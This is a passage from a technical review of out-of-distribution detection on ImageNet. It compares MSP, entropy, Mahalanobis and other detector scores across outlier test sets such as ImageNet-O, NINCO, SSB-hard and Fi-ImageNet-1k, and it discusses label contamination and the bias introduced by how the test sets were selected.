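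In tests of five ImageNet networks on corrupted pictures, artistic renditions and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, CANARY matched or beat MSP on the main measure of ranking quality in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test set. The gains were small, with average AUROC rising from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4 and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16. Feature scores on their own did much worse at this task. On ViT-B/16, ViM reached 0.707, and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores were below chance.

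Shin and Kim attribute the small gains to an overlap between features and confidence. Comparing a residual with the predicted class instead of with all classes improved the AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the residual alone. Once they added MSP, the improvement was only about 0.2 points, because most of the extra information was already in the prediction. Comparing with the predicted class still helped on ImageNet-A, where comparing with all classes sometimes made the combined score worse than MSP alone.

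All these tests used known objects, so they do not show how well CANARY would detect the outliers in ImageNet-O. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an image whose feature is typical of the wrong class, such as a T. rex whose feature resembles that of an ordinary triceratops.

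## Whether the results hold on cleaner and differently built test sets

Much of the evidence against entropy and some of the best evidence for feature scores come from ImageNet-O, which has two weaknesses. Some of its images show objects from the known classes and so are not outliers. And because Hendrycks and colleagues used one network's MSP to select the images, scores that have little in common with MSP have an advantage.

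### Known objects among the outliers

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the popular outlier sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, even in the background. Excluding unclear cases, 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images were contaminated. Given the sample size, the share in the whole set is probably between 16% and 24%.

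Some of these images show a known class under another name. ImageNet-22K, the source of the images, has separate classes for "pickle" and "analytical balance", but ImageNet-1K already includes "cucumber" and "scale". Other images have a suitable label but also happen to show a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

A confidence filter makes contamination worse, because networks tend to be most confident about objects they have learned. Suppose that 5% of a pool of 10,000 pictures show a known object, and that the filter model is highly confident about 60% of these but only 5% of the true outliers. The filter then keeps 300 pictures of known objects and 475 true outliers, so contamination rises from 5% to 39%. Someone has to find the known objects by hand, as the graduate students tried to do for ImageNet-O. They evidently caught many, because several unfiltered sets from the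 same parent collection are even more contaminated.

The 20.2% figure may overstate the problem for the original benchmark, which has only 200 ID classes, so an object from one of the other 800 classes is a legitimate outlier. However, many later tests use all 1,000 classes.

Contamination penalizes good classifiers in particular. *In or Out?* gives the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges confidently enough for a detector to accept the image, which counts as a mistake. A ResNet-50 labeled the same image a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counts as a correct detection.

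### How much contamination lowers the scores

If a share c of the supposed outliers shows known objects, the measured AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = (1 − c) · A + c · B

Here A is the detector's AUROC on the true outliers and B is its AUROC on the contaminated images. A perfect detector has A = 1. If the contaminated images score like ordinary ID images, B = 0.5, so with c = 0.202 the AUROC cannot exceed about 0.90. By the same reasoning, FPR95 cannot fall below 95% of 20.2%, or 19%.

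The actual ceiling on AUROC for ImageNet-O is higher. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) combined each of eight classifiers with 21 detectors. For seven of the eight classifiers, the best AUROC on ImageNet-O was above 0.90, and the highest was 0.958. The detectors must therefore rate the contaminated images as more unusual than ordinary ones, perhaps because the known object is often small or partly hidden.

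The results in *In or Out?* support this. Cleaning removed 91 of the 400 ImageNet-O images, including some unclear ones. With a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, MSP accepted 72 of the 91 removed images (79%), while the Mahalanobis distance accepted 51 (56%).

Contamination does not explain entropy's failure on ImageNet-O. The plain ResNet-50 that Manchingal and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 54.28%, and with B at 0.5, the formula raises this to only 55.4% for the true outliers. Cleaning also made little difference for the ViT-B/16, whose FPR95 fell from 63.0% to 58.3% with MSP and from 35.2% to 29.1% with the Mahalanobis distance.

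Cleaning has a much larger effect on test sets with more contamination. In Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, 57.0% of the images were contaminated, and many of these showed mushrooms, which are a known class. Cleaning the set lowered a similar transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained known objects.

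### An advantage for scores unlike MSP

The results on OpenImage-O already suggested that ImageNet-O exaggerates the advantage of feature scores. A second comparison, also with BiT, shows this more clearly. The table compares Wang and colleagues' AUROCs on ImageNet-O with those that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured on NINCO, their own hand-checked set. Both BiT models were trained only on ImageNet-1K, but they may differ in size.

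| Score | BiT, ImageNet-O | BiT, NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.1% | 80.1% |
| Energy | 63.6% | 75.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| ViM | 83.9% | 77.9% |

MSP is the worst of the four scores on ImageNet-O but the best on NINCO. The large advantage of features over probabilities for this network on ImageNet-O therefore doesn't carry over to NINCO, which a comparison on ImageNet-O alone would not have shown.

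The bias appears to be weaker for networks that differ more from the filter model. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, CLIP's softmax score had an AUROC of 73.6% on NINCO, 78.3% on ImageNet-OOD and 79.5% on ImageNet-O, the filtered set. ImageNet-O was the easiest of the three for the softmax score and the only one on which it beat the maximum logit.

In 2023, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv proposed grading the difficulty of outliers separately for each classifier, instead of filtering them once with a single ResNet-50. A classifier then gains no advantage from being unlike the ResNet-50. But two classifiers may face different images at the same level of difficulty, which makes their scores harder to compare. The images also need cleaning, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 38.2% of their sample from this benchmark. For example,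 the benchmark includes the class "orange tree" although "orange" is a known class. If a good classifier recognizes the oranges, its confidence can make the picture look like a difficult outlier.

One defense of ImageNet-O is that it is a stress test and was never meant to estimate average performance. In the earlier invented example, the filter kept only 3.6% of the outliers, so a detector could miss all of those and still catch most of the original pool.

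This is a good argument for using ImageNet-O to test MSP and entropy, but a weaker one for using it to rank detectors, because nobody selected the images to fool the residual or the Mahalanobis distance. A fair comparison would also need outliers that fool those scores.

Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that a true distribution of outliers always exists, so there may be no correct average to estimate. They recommend reporting results for each class of outliers separately.

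### Other ways to find hard outliers

Several test sets collect difficult outliers without using a confidence cutoff to select them. OpenImage-O has 17,632 photographs that people judged to be outliers, taken from the general collection OpenImages. Its pictures are varied, and only 4.9% of the sample showed known objects, but most modern detectors do fairly well on it.

SSB-hard, part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, instead takes 49,000 pictures from classes that are close to the known ones in WordNet. This closeness makes contamination more likely, and it reached 41.6%. For example, "rainbow lorikeet" counts as an unknown class although "lorikeet" is a known one. Under the strict assumption that contaminated images score like images of known classes, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.79. Bad labels may therefore partly explain the low scores in Park and colleagues' comparison,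 where no detector reached 75%.

ImageNet-OOD, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, has 31,802 pictures. They also come from the parent collection, but the makers inspected every image.

NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", has 5,879 images in 64 classes, which Bitterwolf and colleagues chose to be varied and difficult. More than half of the classes come from Species, and others show food, indoor objects or scenes. The researchers checked every image themselves, using a transformer's five most likely labels as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes, and discarded ambiguous cases.

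They also interpreted the known classes broadly. ImageNet's "orangutan" class has the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as an outlier, because the word "orangutan" covers both. A northern elephant seal counts as an outlier because it is not a sea lion.

The table shows the lowest FPR95 on each set among the 21 detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. EVA02-L is a large vision transformer whose training included ImageNet-21K.

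| Outlier set | Contamination in the sample | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2% | 56.8% | 13.8% |
| NINCO | Removed by hand | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Removed by hand | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 69.2% | 18.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 73.1% | 33.1% |

ImageNet-O is harder than either of the hand-cleaned sets for the ResNet-50, but about as hard as they are for EVA02-L. This fits the view that some of ImageNet-O's difficulty is specific to networks like the filter model, although EVA02-L's training data may have included some of the outliers.

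SSB-hard remains difficult after cleaning. On the sample without known objects, EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 24.0%, about twice the 12.3% on the clean part of ImageNet-O. Outliers from closely related classes are evidently hard to detect even when they were not selected by confidence.

### Which detectors beat MSP on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 11 scores on 26 networks. Plain entropy was not among them, but MSP usually performs about the same. Its AUROC on NINCO ranged from 77.9% to 87.9%, far better than the near-chance results on ImageNet-O. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over the 64 classes:

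| Score | ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1K only | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.2% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 92.7% | 64.6% | 81.2% |
| Nearest neighbor | 85.9% | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.0% | 85.2% | 75.8% |
| ViM | 94.0% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 94.0% | 86.6% | 85.0% |

Relative Mahalanobis was the most reliable alternative to MSP. Its AUROC was higher than MSP's on all 26 networks, and its FPR95 was lower on 22 of them. Scores based on the angle between an image's feature and the class averages also improved on MSP fairly consistently. Energy did not, and its AUROC was lower than MSP's on 11 of the 12 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

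Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped feature scores the most. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether this was because the models had already seen some NINCO classes in pretraining. They found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that do not, so better features are a plausible explanation, at least for NINCO.

Even the best combination, the pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, failed on some classes. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often label as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they confuse with bagels. A transformer trained to distinguish all the ImageNet-21K classes recognized 92% of the same seals as fur seals. The difference between fur seals and sea lions is visible in the photographs, but a network without a fur seal class does not have to learn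 it.

Feature scores can also fail on simple synthetic images, a weakness that tests on natural photographs do not reveal. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of such images, including plain colors and noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With the ConvNeXt-B from the table, ViM and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and gray image, while MSP rejected them all. A broken or covered camera could produce such images, so MSP is the safer choice for this network in that case.

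### Outliers from inside ImageNet

The hardest set in this comparison comes from ImageNet's own validation images. In 2026, a project called ReImageNet relabeled all 50,000 of them and left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators had marked 2,123 of these as uncertain and 474 as belonging to no ImageNet-1K class. Rozumnyi and colleagues used these images to build Fi-ImageNet-1k in three stages:

1. Two annotators examined each image independently. They had a description by the model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that another model ranked as most similar, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label.
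2. If both reached the same verdict, it became final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator reviewed the image with them, and all three had to agree.

They accepted an image as an outlier only if they could name what it showed and saw no known object in it. This left 655 outliers of 522 kinds. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. Another 962 images showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside the known classes, 197 contained a known object.

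The selection depends on human error instead of a network's confidence. ImageNet's original annotators had accepted each picture as an example of a known class, so many of the outliers closely resemble one. Because the outliers come from the validation set, a detector cannot identify them by photographic style.

No combination of the eight classifiers and 21 detectors had an FPR95 below 64.4%. That result came from DINOv3-7B, a vision model that learned from unlabeled images, with a newly trained last layer. Its detector was the relative Mahalanobis distance on features of equal length, the correction from *Mahalanobis++*. Mahalanobis scores with this correction had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers, though often by a small margin. These are some of the AUROCs:

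| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.8% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| GEN | 71.4% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| ViM | 71.4% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 61.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, equal lengths | 74.2% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 80.6% |

MSP does worse here than on NINCO but much better than a ResNet-50's MSP on ImageNet-O. Accuracy rises from 84.9% for the ResNet-50 to 91.5% for EVA02-L, but MSP's AUROC rises by less than three points. This is evidence against the view that a good classifier with a threshold on its logits is sufficient, which Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute to the makers of SSB-hard. The view has more support on NINCO, where MSP's FPR95 falls roughly in line with gains in accuracy.

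Rozumnyi and colleagues tested plain entropy only on eight models that, like CLIP, match images with text. On four of them, entropy had the lowest FPR95 of seven logit scores, but that was still between 71.8% and 82.9%. Entropy's weakness therefore persists, and the other scores computed from the same logits share it.

Giving these models names for things outside the known classes helped much more. The detector then measures how much of an image's similarity goes to the known names:

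s = Σ_known exp(similarity/τ) / Σ_all exp(similarity/τ)

Here τ is a constant, and a low s suggests an outlier. When GPT-5.4 wrote 20 related names per known class, the average FPR95 was 58.6%, compared with 77.8% for the best logit scores. The best single model reached about 51%. With the correct names of the outliers, the average fell to 13.8%. The models can therefore distinguish most of these outliers from known objects, but someone has to guess the right names in advance.

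With 655 images, FPR95 has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points, which is far too small to explain the difficulty. A more serious concern is that ImageNet's training labels probably contain similar mistakes. If some training pictures of barbs are also labeled "electric ray", the network may have learned to give that wrong answer confidently. The barb is still an outlier under the class-based definition, but the failure is then partly due to the training data.

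### Recognizing the dataset instead of the outlier

Even with clean images, a test can be unfair if the detector has learned from outliers in the test set. Some methods use sample outliers to set a constant or learn how to combine several scores. Researchers usually test such a method on other images from the same outlier set. This means the detector can't score well just by memorizing images, but it may still have learned to recognize the set.

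Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect by holding out entire sets. For ImageNet they used SSB-hard, NINCO, OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and Textures. They fitted each detector either on half of the set under test or on images from the other four sets, then scored it on the same remaining images. These are the average AUROCs over 11 networks:

| Detector | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on the other sets |
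|---|---|---|
| Reference score, nothing fitted | 89.13% | 89.13% |
| One tuned constant | 89.91% | 89.39% |
| Linear combination of 13 scores | 92.09% | 90.15% |
| Linear score on the whole feature | 98.91% | 91.65% |

The linear score on the whole feature beats the reference by 9.78 points, but by only 2.52 points when the outlier set is new. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the same kind of detector falls from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the reference score's 80.84%.

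The cause is geometric. Let Δ be the difference between the average feature of an outlier set and that of the ID images, measured relative to normal variation, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average difference for the other sets. For a linear score, the separation lost on a new set is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

A separation of d gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2). With ‖Δ‖ = 2, the usual check gives an AUROC of 0.92. On a new set, it falls to 0.90 if cos θ is 0.9 and to 0.71 if cos θ is 0.4. Across networks and detectors, the ranking of losses predicted by the formula closely matched the measured ranking, with a correlation of 0.973.

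The angle depends on whether the detector's inputs show which known class an image resembles. For example, pictures of plants may lie near the flower classes, so a detector fitted on them can learn to flag anything that looks like a flower. This works on other plant pictures but not on pictures of donuts. To test this explanation, Lee and Kang fitted detectors on an image's distances to all the classes, with and without sorting the distances by size. Sorting removes the information about which class each distance belongs to, and it reduced the average loss on ImageNet from 8.33 points to 3.11.

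Lee and Kang's results suggest some caution about the scores of ODIN and QUAM, which were tuned on ImageNet-O itself. They did not test ImageNet-O, but on their ImageNet sets, tuning a single constant on the target set inflated the AUROC by only 0.52 points. Choosing the constant on a separate validation set caused no inflation. Entropy and MSP avoid the problem because neither requires fitting to sample outliers.
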